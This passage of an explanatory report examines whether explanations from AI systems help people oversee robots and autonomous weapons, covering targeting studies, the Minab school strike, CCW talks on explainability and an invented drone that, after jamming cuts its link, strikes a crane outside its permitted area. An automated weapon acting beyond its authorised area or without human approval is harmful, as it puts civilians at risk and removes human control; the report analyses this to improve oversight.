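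Another 2026 experiment points the same way, but the evidence is weaker than first reported. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that people caught an AI system's mistakes 16.2% of the time when it explained its answers in fluent prose and 37.5% of the time when it gave only a confidence figure. The researchers originally called this a "Persuasion Paradox". In an August revision, they reported that the differences among their four kinds of support fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). They dropped the phrase and concluded that no single kind of support works for every task.

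Explanations may mislead novices more than experts. *AI y tế hỗ trợ chẩn đoán bệnh*, an article on the news site VietNamNet, describes a study of AI advice on skin conditions. People without medical training tended to believe a language model's explanations whether or not the explanations were correct, and became more confident in their own wrong answers. Doctors were less easily misled, and did best when they saw only the system's prediction. People also relied more on the AI when they saw its explanation before forming their own view.

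Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* offers a reason for much of this pattern. People are more likely to engage with an explanation when checking it is easier than doing the task themselves. In one earlier experiment, participants could check an AI system's answer to a question about a passage by answering the question themselves or by studying the system's explanation. Both took the same effort, so people tended to accept the system's answer.

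The reconnaissance and vehicle experiments used fixed templates, short statements and diagrams, most of which were quick to read, and none used explanations written by a language model. Their results therefore give little reassurance about a robot that answers in persuasive paragraphs, especially if the operator is new to the task and cannot see what the robot sees.

### Choosing what the operator sees

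What the robot should show depends first on whether the operator has independent information. An operator with a map, camera image or patrol report can compare the robot's reasons with it, particularly a specific doubt such as the effect of fog. An operator without such information will get more from a confidence level, provided the robot's confidence falls when it is wrong. Predicted results help a supervisor anticipate what the robot will do, but they should replace less useful details on the screen rather than add to them.

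For the café, a message could combine the two successful reports: "I think the café is safe. I am 70% confident. My camera found nobody, but my microphone picked up hostile voices." The soldier can see from the confidence level how much the sensors disagree, and from the findings which ones disagree. Wang and colleagues tested these reports on separate groups, so it is unknown whether the combination works better than either one alone. The combined message should at least make the broken camera easier to identify.

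Asking operators to decide before they see the robot's advice might also reduce over-reliance, as the skin study suggests. This is practical for someone comparing routes before a mission, but less so for a soldier at a door who sent the robot ahead because there was no other way to see inside.

A better remedy for the undetected fault is to let the robot learn from what the soldier finds. Wang and colleagues propose adding the possibility of a broken sensor to the robot's model, so that it relies less on the camera after each miss. Suppose the robot starts with a 5% probability that its camera is broken and would miss every gunman, while a working camera misses 30%. That probability rises to 15% after the soldier finds one gunman the camera missed, 37% after two and 66% after three. If the camera then detected no gunman at the next café, the robot would estimate a 25% chance that one was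 there, instead of 12.5%. Because 25% is above the 22% threshold, the robot would advise wearing gear. It could also report that its camera probably needs repair.

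## Do explanations improve decisions to use force?

Researchers who have studied this question with military personnel used decision-support systems, which recommend a strike for a person to approve or reject, and none used a robot that explained its own actions. Some of their results probably apply to robots too, because an operator approving a drone's attack and an officer approving a target from a database both have to decide whether to believe a machine's report about something they usually cannot inspect themselves. But the officer judges a file that may have taken weeks to assemble and can ask a colleague about it, while the operator judges what a drone's sensors picked up moments ago, perhaps over a failing link. The experiments also did not cover explanations of past actions, such as why a drone turned back.

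### More detail, less reluctance

The largest study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in July in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who judged intelligence about a target that came from either an AI system or human analysts. According to the University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the main question was whether participants would defer to the machine because it seemed objective or prefer human analysts because they doubted AI.

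*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, especially when the strike would cause high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky calls it a single study with clear limitations.

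The second experiment added three points of source data to each strike scenario, according to a reader's summary posted under security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky reports that the extra detail eliminated the gap between intelligence from humans and intelligence from machines. The paper's abstract makes a slightly weaker claim, that explanatory features reduced algorithm aversion and promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations.

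Another reader of Schneier's blog asked how an analyst who sees some of a system's inputs can tell whether it has left out others. Three pieces of source data could be accurate while a fourth, not shown, contradicted them. A third reader wondered whether the participants were more careful because researchers were studying them, since press reports from Gaza described officers approving targets within seconds.

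### Better decisions or only more approvals?

Closing the gap improves decisions only if the extra approvals go to the right strikes. The abstract and Shereshevsky's summary report how willing participants were to approve strikes, but not how accurate their decisions were.

An invented example shows why the approval rate cannot settle the matter. Suppose a system recommends 100 strikes, of which 80 are sound and 20 would hit the wrong building. Officers approve 60 of them, but would approve 76 if the same recommendations came from human analysts. The designers add explanatory detail, and approvals of the machine's recommendations also rise to 76. This could happen in several ways:

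| Effect of the added detail | Sound strikes approved | Mistaken strikes approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detail yet | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Officers tell sound from mistaken more easily | 74 | 2 | 76 |
| Officers become readier to approve anything | 62 | 14 | 76 |
| Mistaken recommendations look convincing | 58 | 18 | 76 |

The gap closes completely in each of the last three rows, but the number of mistaken strikes ranges from 2 to 18. "More thoughtful evaluations" would fit the first of these rows. The innovation-screening experiment by Lane and colleagues, in which written rationales increased agreement with an AI without further improving decisions, would fit the second. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by using recommendations they know to be wrong, like some of the scout robot's.

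Men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary also approved more strikes. These traits have no bearing on whether a building is a military target, so the approval rate depends partly on the characteristics of the people deciding.

Calling the participants' reluctance "aversion" implies that they should have trusted the machine as much as the human officers. That is reasonable if both were equally accurate, but the participants may have had no way to know that. Their extra caution when expected collateral damage was high also makes sense, because doubt about a source matters more when a mistake would kill 20 civilians than when it would destroy an empty shed.

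Even with perfect recommendations, more approvals are not always better. Shereshevsky notes that the law of war permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and that armed forces often hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they cannot attack everything. In the essay's example, analysts might identify 100 lawful targets a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day. If better explanations raised approvals by 16 percentage points, as in the invented example, they would add 16 strikes a year with the analysts' targets and eight a day with the AI system's. Shereshevsky worries that decision-support systems could make destruction far more extensive without anyone breaking the law. This argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky leaves open whether armies without such systems would show more restraint.

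Ben Daniel (2026) alleges in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI gave mass bombing "the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions". If so, attaching a reason to every recommendation could strengthen that appearance even if the approving officer never read the reasons.

### Cadets who could see the answer

Kahn and colleagues knew which advice in their study was wrong. They surveyed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, taken from a 2022 survey in nine countries.

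Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft obscured. They then usually received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested or still being tested, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. It came without reasons, so the study cannot show how an explanation would have affected their decisions.

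Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for civilians. When only rounds with wrong advice are counted, the statistically adjusted estimates are 8.3% and 18.2%. During practice, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52%, little better than guessing. The difference in bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. They suggest that military education may explain this difference, though they did not test this.

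The reported rates of algorithm aversion are much higher, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians, but they are probably inflated. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice. The advice was right half the time, so it should have contradicted the cadets in about 262 of those rounds, but the researchers counted 516.

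The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who correctly identified an aircraft, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as rejecting good advice. If the cadets were right as often as in practice, this would account for about 200 of the 229 cases of "aversion". This casts doubt on the finding that people discount good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The bias figures do not have this problem, because only a person who started with the right answer could switch to the wrong one.

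Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a source described as extensively tested as for one described as still being tested. Whether the source was an AI or a human made no significant difference. The descriptions did not predict which advice was right, so relying on them could not make cadets more accurate. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' behavior as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it was a sensible response to what the researchers had told them.

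Unlike the cadets, the Israeli participants cared whether the source was human. This may be because their tasks differed. The cadets were identifying an aircraft they could partly see, while the Israelis were approving an attack that might kill civilians.

### Labels that made no difference

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the situation of someone operating an armed robot. Its 81 participants, trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, played a gunner who controls a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres away and covers colleagues on foot. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a person appeared carrying a rifle, a handgun, a camera or a phone. They could click a mouse to shoot, but had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

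Some clips had boxes and labels imitating those of software that detects and names objects on a screen. Half of the labels were wrong. A first group of 54 people saw clear footage. The labels made no significant difference, so the researchers darkened and blurred the footage for a second group of 27, and again found no significant difference. In the clear footage, participants decided correctly 78.6% of the time with correct labels, 78.2% with none and 75.9% with incorrect ones. In the blurred footage, they did best with incorrect labels, at 72.2%, probably by chance.

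The researchers conclude that such software has little influence in straightforward situations where people trust what they see, but one of the situations was not straightforward. When a person in military clothing took out an object, the researchers' statistical model estimates a 94% chance of a correct decision if the object was a rifle, but only 32% if it was an unusually shaped camera. In the camera case, about two in three participants would therefore have shot somebody who posed no threat. A correct label could have prevented this, but the model estimates that in the clear footage correct labels were no better than incorrect ones.

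Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report correct decisions 96.1% of the time for holding fire and 68.9% for shooting in the clear footage. They describe the participants as hesitant to pull the trigger, which does not fit these estimates. The figures make sense if they are percentages of the choices participants made, meaning that nearly all decisions to hold fire were right and 31% of the shots were wrong.

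Participants were overwhelmingly confident in their decisions, even when they were wrong, and more so when the footage was blurred. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a shorter article on the same experiments by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, gives two possible reasons why participants ignored the labels. People tend to prefer what they see to second-hand information, and the researchers had warned participants that labels could be wrong.

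The second group was also small. With the rifle in the blurred footage, the model's estimated rate of correct decisions was 87% with an incorrect label and 70% with no label. The difference was large but, with 27 people, not statistically significant. Even an incorrect label might help by drawing the eye to an object, and a larger study could test this.

In both the Australian and West Point experiments, the machine was right half the time. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a person is armed, that is no better than a coin toss, so participants who ignored the advice were behaving sensibly. A real system with that accuracy would be useless, so we can learn little from these experiments about how an officer would treat a system's advice on the 51st target after seeing it get the first 50 right.

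The labels also were not explanations, because they named an object without showing why the software chose that name. A label reading "rifle, 55%, barrel not visible" (an invented example) would give the gunner a reason to wait for a better view, and the gunner could check it against the person on the screen. An operator who receives only text messages from a drone behind a ridge needs an explanation more but has less to check it against.

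### Two errors in opposite directions

In one of the two best-known cases from real operations, in 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct identification of an airliner as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. An explanation might have helped by giving the crew something specific to check against their belief that they were under attack. This is speculation, since a crew under extreme stress may ignore a reason as easily as an identification.

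In the Israeli experiments in *Black Box Warfare*, the machine provided the case for a strike, so distrust of it led to fewer attacks. On the Vincennes, distrust led to the attack because the ship's system had in effect advised against firing. An explanation that makes people more willing to accept a machine's output can therefore prevent or cause civilian deaths, depending on what the machine recommends. Software that only nominates targets never recommends sparing one, so greater acceptance of its output can only add strikes.

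On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, people acted on wrong information from a machine, and a strike hit a school in session at Minab in southern Iran. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), an interview from the American broadcaster NPR, reports at least 156 dead, 120 of them children, and other counts are close. NPR has confirmed that a preliminary internal Pentagon investigation found the United States responsible.

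The role of AI is less certain. Most of what is public comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg. NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'* relays their account:

1. Nearly a decade ago, builders put up the school on land that a naval unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards had previously occupied.
2. Nobody corrected the site's classification as a Revolutionary Guards facility.
3. Before the war, US personnel entered the site with other potential targets into the Maven Smart System, software by the company Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data to support targeting.
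4. The school emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day.

The officials added that some personnel at US Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI. Bloomberg also reported that Pentagon investigators had identified flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI as contributing factors in the school strike, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October that he believed a human had made the decision with help from AI. His view is compatible with the officials' account, because a person can approve a target that software recommended. The Pentagon had not yet published its inquiry, and the role of AI remained unresolved, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*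 (2026).

It is unclear from these accounts whether officers would have chosen the site without Maven, since the wrong classification was older than the recommendation. The accounts also do not describe what reasons, if any, Maven displayed. A faithful explanation of its choice might have been "Classified as a Revolutionary Guards naval facility," which would have reported the software's reasoning accurately but misidentified the school. The scout robot that had not detected its broken camera failed in the same way. "Classification older than the main building on this site" would have been more useful, but the system could have produced that line only by comparing the old record with newer images.

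A clearer display would also have limited value if the problem lay in the command's procedures. Kahn and colleagues note that standing procedures can instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer could then notice and understand the warning and still be expected to approve.

Other records from war are even less informative about explanations. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, finds no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced harm and reports that civilian harm increased when the United States introduced it. Changes in how the United States fought there could also have contributed, and the finding concerns the software as a whole. According to Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, an opinion piece, the US Department of War could not determine whether it had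 used AI in reported strikes in Iraq in 2024 that killed civilians. Without knowing which strikes involved AI, a military cannot compare strikes made with and without explanations. None of these wartime accounts makes that comparison, and all three experiments took place on screens, so none of this evidence tests explanations from an armed system in the field.

### What an explanation can do in 20 seconds

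The time officers spend on each wartime targeting decision is disputed. GreatReporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) relays an investigation of Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each proposed target and adding nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Sources also described an internal assessment that about one identification in ten was wrong. The Israeli military disputes this account. It says Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that being listed there does not by itself make someone a lawful target. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports about seconds per target were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

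If the officer's figure of 20 seconds is right, there is little time for any explanation. A person who reads 240 words a minute can read 80 words in 20 seconds, with no time left to check them. In the seven seconds that some of the West Point rounds allowed, the same person could read only 28. The officer could absorb one fact and act on it, if it is the right one, such as "Phone changed hands last week". A general account of how the system scores people would use up the time without helping.

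The technology also doesn't limit checks to 20 seconds. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Ten minutes each would take about 6,170 hours, which 26 people could complete in a month of eight-hour days. Ten minutes may still be too short to establish who someone is, but it would be enough to open the source material behind a recommendation.

Georgia Tech (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the US military, helped by AI, struck 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war. That is one every 86 seconds, but people had longer for each decision because many worked at once and planners had chosen targets before the war began. The target at Minab was a building, which could not move, so there was time before the war for someone to compare the record with a recent image. An explanation could have prompted them to do so.

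Smaller staffs also limit scrutiny. Kahn and colleagues cite research on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven and 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. If the output is the same, people now spend about a hundredth as much time on each target. Much of the saving may be in collecting and sorting data, which software can do well. But the people who used to do that work also had chances to notice that something was wrong, and only the remaining staff see an explanation on the final screen.

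Some targets move, leaving commanders only minutes to decide. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a case in which an AI highlights one building among many while aircraft are running low on fuel. By then, the software has already narrowed the options the commander will consider. An explanation of why it chose that building would not cover the ones it filtered out, so the commander would also need to see the runners-up.

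In September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a US congressional commission that AI had cut decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that an approval button does not by itself demonstrate control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). People who make the final decision often lack the information, the time or the ability to challenge the recommendation, and a person supervising several systems may not spot a wrong one in time to intervene. An explanation can supply some of the information they lack, but reading it takes up some of their limited time.

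For an armed robot, the most useful explanations may come before launch. The operator could ask what the robot will treat as a target, see examples of what it accepts and rejects, and find out how it would classify a man carrying an oddly shaped camera. Once the robot has found someone and the operator has only seconds to decide, a short warning that the identification is uncertain can still be a reason to hold fire. The warning helps only if the robot waits for the operator's answer and treats a lost link as a "no".

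## Does human control of a weapon depend on its explanations?

The law of war already applies to weapons that find and attack targets on their own, although no treaty specifically covers them. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. These duties fall on people, and autonomy makes them harder to meet. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Governments and scholars disagree about whether that person needs explanations from the weapon or only needs to be able to predict what it will do.

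### What American policy requires

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give them feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

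A weapon could meet these requirements and still surprise everyone, as in this invented case. A commander sends an armed drone to search 12 kilometres of a valley road for enemy air-defence vehicles. For 40 minutes it may attack any it finds without further approval. The operator can stop it by radio, but if it loses contact, it is set to keep searching until the time is up and then fly home. Twelve minutes into the flight, jamming cuts the link. The drone returns on time with one missile missing, having destroyed a mobile crane in a village two kilometres beyond the end of its stretch of road.

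While the link worked, the operator's screen could have satisfied the directive by showing the drone's position, the ends of its stretch, the minutes left, the link's status and a stop button. In the scheme of Chen and colleagues, nearly all of this is Level 1 information. The screen would have been more useful if it had also warned the operator before launch that the drone would keep attacking without a link, and that the stop button would then not work.

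The directive also requires relevant personnel to be able to explain the weapon's technology and data sources. An engineer at a test range could meet that requirement even if the operator received no explanation. Another clause requires confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. With the link down, the drone could not get that input, so its only option under this clause was to break off, which it did not do.

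### What countries agreed in September 2026

Much of the international debate takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a text. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts drafted elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons.

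The group's draft of December 2025, the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), did not mention explainability. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to achieve it:

- A person assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.
- Commanders limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, so that they can anticipate and control the effects.
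- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention.
- People can switch the weapon off in time, and/or it can disable or destroy itself.

The draft also called for understandable interfaces, training in what the weapon can and cannot do, and investigations of incidents that may have broken the law. The drone's orders would have satisfied much of the draft, since they limited its targets, area and time. Because of the "and/or", even a radio switch that jamming can block might have counted as a way to turn the drone off.

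By July 2026, the draft also required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted to keep these requirements. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it argued that, combined with a proposed ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires, they would put into practice the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks.

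On 3 September, with a day and a half left, the chair circulated a revision that kept the first three requirements but dropped explainability. The UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript of that morning's session, records the chair saying that some delegations did not consider these terms agreed in the law of war or think they had a shared meaning. Chile recorded its concern about the deletion, according to the UN transcript of the afternoon session. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots said it could not see why the word had been removed, since explainability had always been one of the measures for ensuring that people understand these weapons well enough.

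A speaker from Nottingham University proposed restoring the word and defining all four terms:

| Term | Proposed definition | What it would mean for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Recording, retaining and reconstructing inputs, outputs and behaviour | Investigators can replay the flight |
| Reliability | Probability of correct function and of the anticipated effects | Testers know how often it misidentifies vehicles |
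| Predictability | Reliably anticipating outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions | The commander knows what it will do without a link |
| Explainability | Understanding inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions | Someone knows what makes it take a vehicle for a launcher |

Even the proposed definition of explainability requires only that people understand the weapon, which they could do through tests and manuals without the weapon giving reasons. Dropping the term "explainability" therefore makes little difference to what appears on an operator's screen. It could matter more to the officials who approve weapons, because they would lose one ground for rejecting a weapon that passes its tests when nobody can say how it tells a launcher from a crane.

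The same revision weakened a duty to ensure that people understand these weapons. It required only that people *can* understand them, because the chair considered actual understanding difficult to ensure. The new wording may be satisfied if the engineers who built the drone can understand it, even if the officer who launches it does not. The revision also added "as feasible" to a paragraph on human judgement. Sri Lanka objected, fearing that the words would turn a legal duty into an operational preference.

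The group adopted its report by consensus on the evening of 4 September. The text has the agreement of 128 countries, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The chair presented it the following week at a meeting transcribed in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The chair said it requires control and human judgement, and that its measures against risk are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The chair's summary did not mention explainability.

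Governments already interpret the agreed words differently. Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that "control" and "human judgement" set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. Russia told the later meeting that each state should decide what form control takes. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

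In November, the CCW's review conference had to decide what to do with the text. Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Governments instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Russia obstructed stricter limits and the United States did not support binding rules, according to a Guardian report relayed in LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). The experts could therefore still restore explainability to the text or weaken its remaining requirements.

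### Soldiers as handlers

In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), the philosopher Nathan Wood argues that explanations mainly serve the engineers who design weapons and the people who investigate faults, while soldiers need to predict what the weapon will do. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. An anti-radiation missile, for example, flies towards the radio signals of an enemy radar. A soldier who knows when it works and when it fails can use it responsibly without being able to explain why it picked one radar over another.

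The drone on the valley road is harder to predict because its software has no such simple rule for recognising vehicles in camera images. Wood's answer for these weapons depends on the operator's role. If the operator is off the loop, nobody receives an explanation given during the mission. An explanation given beforehand would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light in which the weapon might encounter a target, so it would be either incomplete or too long to use.

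Wood worries that explanations will mislead operators who can still intervene. One example comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who showed two heatmaps, which mark the parts of a picture that software relied on. One marked the evidence that the picture showed a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it showed a flute, yet they looked almost the same. A fuller explanation might expose such a mistake but would take longer to read than combat allows. Wood also expects armed forces to treat explainability as a formality. If the screen explains everything, commanders may assume that anyone with general training can run the weapon.

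Wood instead proposes that soldiers train with a particular system for a long time, as handlers do with military dogs. A handler can't read a dog's mind, but knows when it will behave, when it might do something unexpected and when it will reliably misbehave. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in the family dog, Buddy, including sniffing for a place to relieve himself and for food that may be poisonous. A written guide would not help a stranger much, because the stranger would not know how Buddy normally sniffs.

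The example also shows that handlers need to know the reasons for behavior. Wood writes that what Buddy's owner must do, such as putting him on a leash, depends on why Buddy is sniffing. The owner infers the reason from long experience with Buddy, not from an explanation. A drone's handler could do the same only while able to watch the drone.

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) acknowledges many differences between dogs and machines and treats the comparison as a starting point. Drones running the same software should behave alike in the same conditions, so a handler's experience with one applies to the others, which is an advantage over dogs. Dogs have an advantage too, because a handler's knowledge of a machine could go out of date within weeks. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) points out that developers may retrain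 a model in that time, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version.

The handler model is legally attractive because it makes clear who is responsible when the weapon does harm. It also requires handlers to know more than how often the weapon hits its target. Wood notes that a system can reliably find and strike enemy vehicles without accounting for nearby civilians.

Kahn and colleagues fault the crew of the USS Vincennes for disregarding the ship's system. Wood instead quotes an account that blames overconfidence in the system and a poor interface, and concludes that better teamwork between people and machines would have prevented the disaster, whether or not the system could explain itself. But a clearer interface might have helped the crew in either account, and one purpose of explanations is to make a system's information clear.

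### Why the law might require reasons

The legal case for explainability starts from the duty to judge each attack. During the September negotiations, one delegation called predictability, explainability and traceability foundations of meaningful human control, according to the UN transcript. Maoz makes a similar point in warning about an illusion of control.

A published error rate is not always enough for such a judgment. Suppose testers show the drone 1,000 civilian vehicles and it mistakes 20 of them for air-defence launchers. A commander might accept that 2% error rate on a road with little traffic. But suppose all 20 mistakes were among the 40 cranes in the test, so that the drone was wrong about half of them. Sending it over a village with a building site would then be reckless, and a commander who knew only the 2% figure could not tell.

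Wood could rightly reply that an experienced handler would know about the cranes from training. Knowing when the drone fails would be enough to keep it away from cranes, but knowing why it fails would also help with vehicles that nobody tested. If a raised boom misleads the drone, a fire engine with its ladder up is in danger too. If the cause is green paint, the fire engine is safe but a green tractor may not be. Engineers could find the cause by editing the boom out of the test images, so the drone itself does not have to supply the reason.

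Opponents of opaque weapons also argue that prediction fails in new situations. Wood quotes a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, in which Arthur Holland Michel imagines a drone mapping a network of tunnels. However reliable the drone is, the people who send it can't know what it will meet, so they can't know exactly what it will do. Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier sent into the tunnels, and that what matters is whether people can predict the response to a given situation.

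The comparison with soldiers is limited because a commander and a soldier share a great deal of common sense, and the commander can ask the soldier afterwards what happened. An image-recognition model can fail in ways no person would. Wood and Rebera accept that an opaque weapon may make mistakes its users could not foresee, and they rely on the trained judgment and intuition of the people who decide whether to use it. But people develop good intuition through feedback, and a weapon that operates out of contact provides little.

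The timing of the legal judgment supports Wood. The commander has to judge the expected effects before launching the drone with permission to attack. After that, nobody decides on the individual strike, so an explanation of it comes too late to inform a decision. The exception is when the operator still has a link to the drone. The law of war requires attackers to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, and an operator can do this only with some information about what the weapon has found.

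Tighter limits on targets would reduce the need for both prediction and explanation. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. As an example of a target to avoid, it gives a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a time and has gone back to civilian use. A weapon told to attack that bus could act exactly as predicted, explain itself faithfully and still hit civilians. But limits on targets would still depend on how well the weapon recognises them. The drone in the valley had orders to attack only air-defence vehicles, and it hit a crane.

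### What went wrong in the valley

After the drone lands, its log shows two mistakes. The jammer had also been imitating positioning satellites, so the drone calculated that it was still above the permitted road when it was two kilometres past the road's end. Its camera software then mistook the crane's raised boom for a missile launcher.

A good handler who had seen the drone misidentify cranes in training might have prevented the mistake about the crane by refusing to launch near a building site or by asking for a wider margin around the village. The handler would not have needed an explanation from the drone.

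The navigation error is harder to learn from experience. Suppose the handler has flown the drone 60 times, four of them with the link deliberately cut. If a fault appears on one flight in 20, the handler has only about a 5% chance of never seeing it in 60 flights (0.95⁶⁰). If a fault appears on one in four flights without a link, the chance of never seeing it in the four such flights is about 32% (0.75⁴). A fault that needs both a lost link and false satellite signals will not appear unless someone tests the two together.

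An explanation from the drone would not have saved the village either. The drone might have reported, "Air-defence launcher inside permitted area, 91% confident," but nobody would have received the message because the link was down. Even if the link had been working, a camera image of a crane among houses would have helped the operator more than a message that accurately reported the drone's two mistaken conclusions.

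Once the link is gone, only safeguards on board can help. The drone could have checked its satellite position against one calculated from a camera tracking the ground, and held fire when the two differed by two kilometres. It could also have stopped attacking when it lost contact. That would have protected the village, but it would also let an enemy disarm the drone with a jammer. Armed forces want weapons that can carry on alone partly because jamming is less likely to stop them, so they are likely to oppose a general rule that weapons must stop attacking when they lose contact.

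### Before launch and after an incident

Another position is that explanations matter most before a weapon's launch and after an incident, and much less during the engagement. Wood agrees about engineers. A stronger version extends the claim to commanders and investigators, who have to make decisions about the weapon without having built it.

Wood's objection that an explanation before launch would be too long or incomplete applies to a general account of how the weapon works. A commander can ask narrower questions about today's mission. Engineers can give a short answer to "What will it do if it loses both the link and its satellite positioning?" by running the drone's software in a simulator. "Which civilian vehicles has it mistaken for launchers?" can be answered with a few pictures. The commander learns from the answers what the drone will do, and the reasons behind them help the commander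 judge whether the drone will behave the same way in the valley.

This works only if someone thinks of the right question, but engineers can test some combinations of problems in advance. Ten possible problems, such as a lost link, false satellite signals, smoke and low sun, make 45 pairs, so simulating 20 flights for each pair takes 900 flights. These would have included the combination that sent the drone to the village. The tests would still miss faults that need three problems at once, as well as any problem that the engineers left off the list or simulated incorrectly.

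After an incident, investigators can use the log to distinguish causes that look the same from outside. The strike beyond the permitted area could have come from an operator who typed the wrong boundary, a fault in the navigation software or a deception by the enemy. The boundary entered at launch, the position the drone calculated and its images of the ground would show which happened. The cause matters for responsibility because, under the December draft, people and states remain accountable for these weapons and cannot transfer that responsibility to machines. If the commander already knew that the drone mistook cranes for launchers, the commander shares responsibility with the developer for the strike on the crane.

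The traceability requirement kept in the September revision would help here, because investigators need the recorded inputs more than an explanation generated by the weapon. If the drone had been a munition that destroyed itself on impact, they would have only its settings at launch, its messages up to the twelfth minute and a copy of its software. They could feed false satellite signals to the software and see whether it again strayed past the end of the road. If it did, false signals would be a likely cause, but the test wouldn't prove it.

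This position goes too far if it is applied to every weapon. An operator who still has a link to the weapon and a few minutes to decide can use an explanation during the engagement. Operators in the simulated IMPACT experiments used explanations to reject bad plans, although studies of strike decisions have not yet shown a similar benefit. Armed forces could also use the limited value of explanations for weapons out of contact as an excuse to leave explanations out of weapons that wait for approval.

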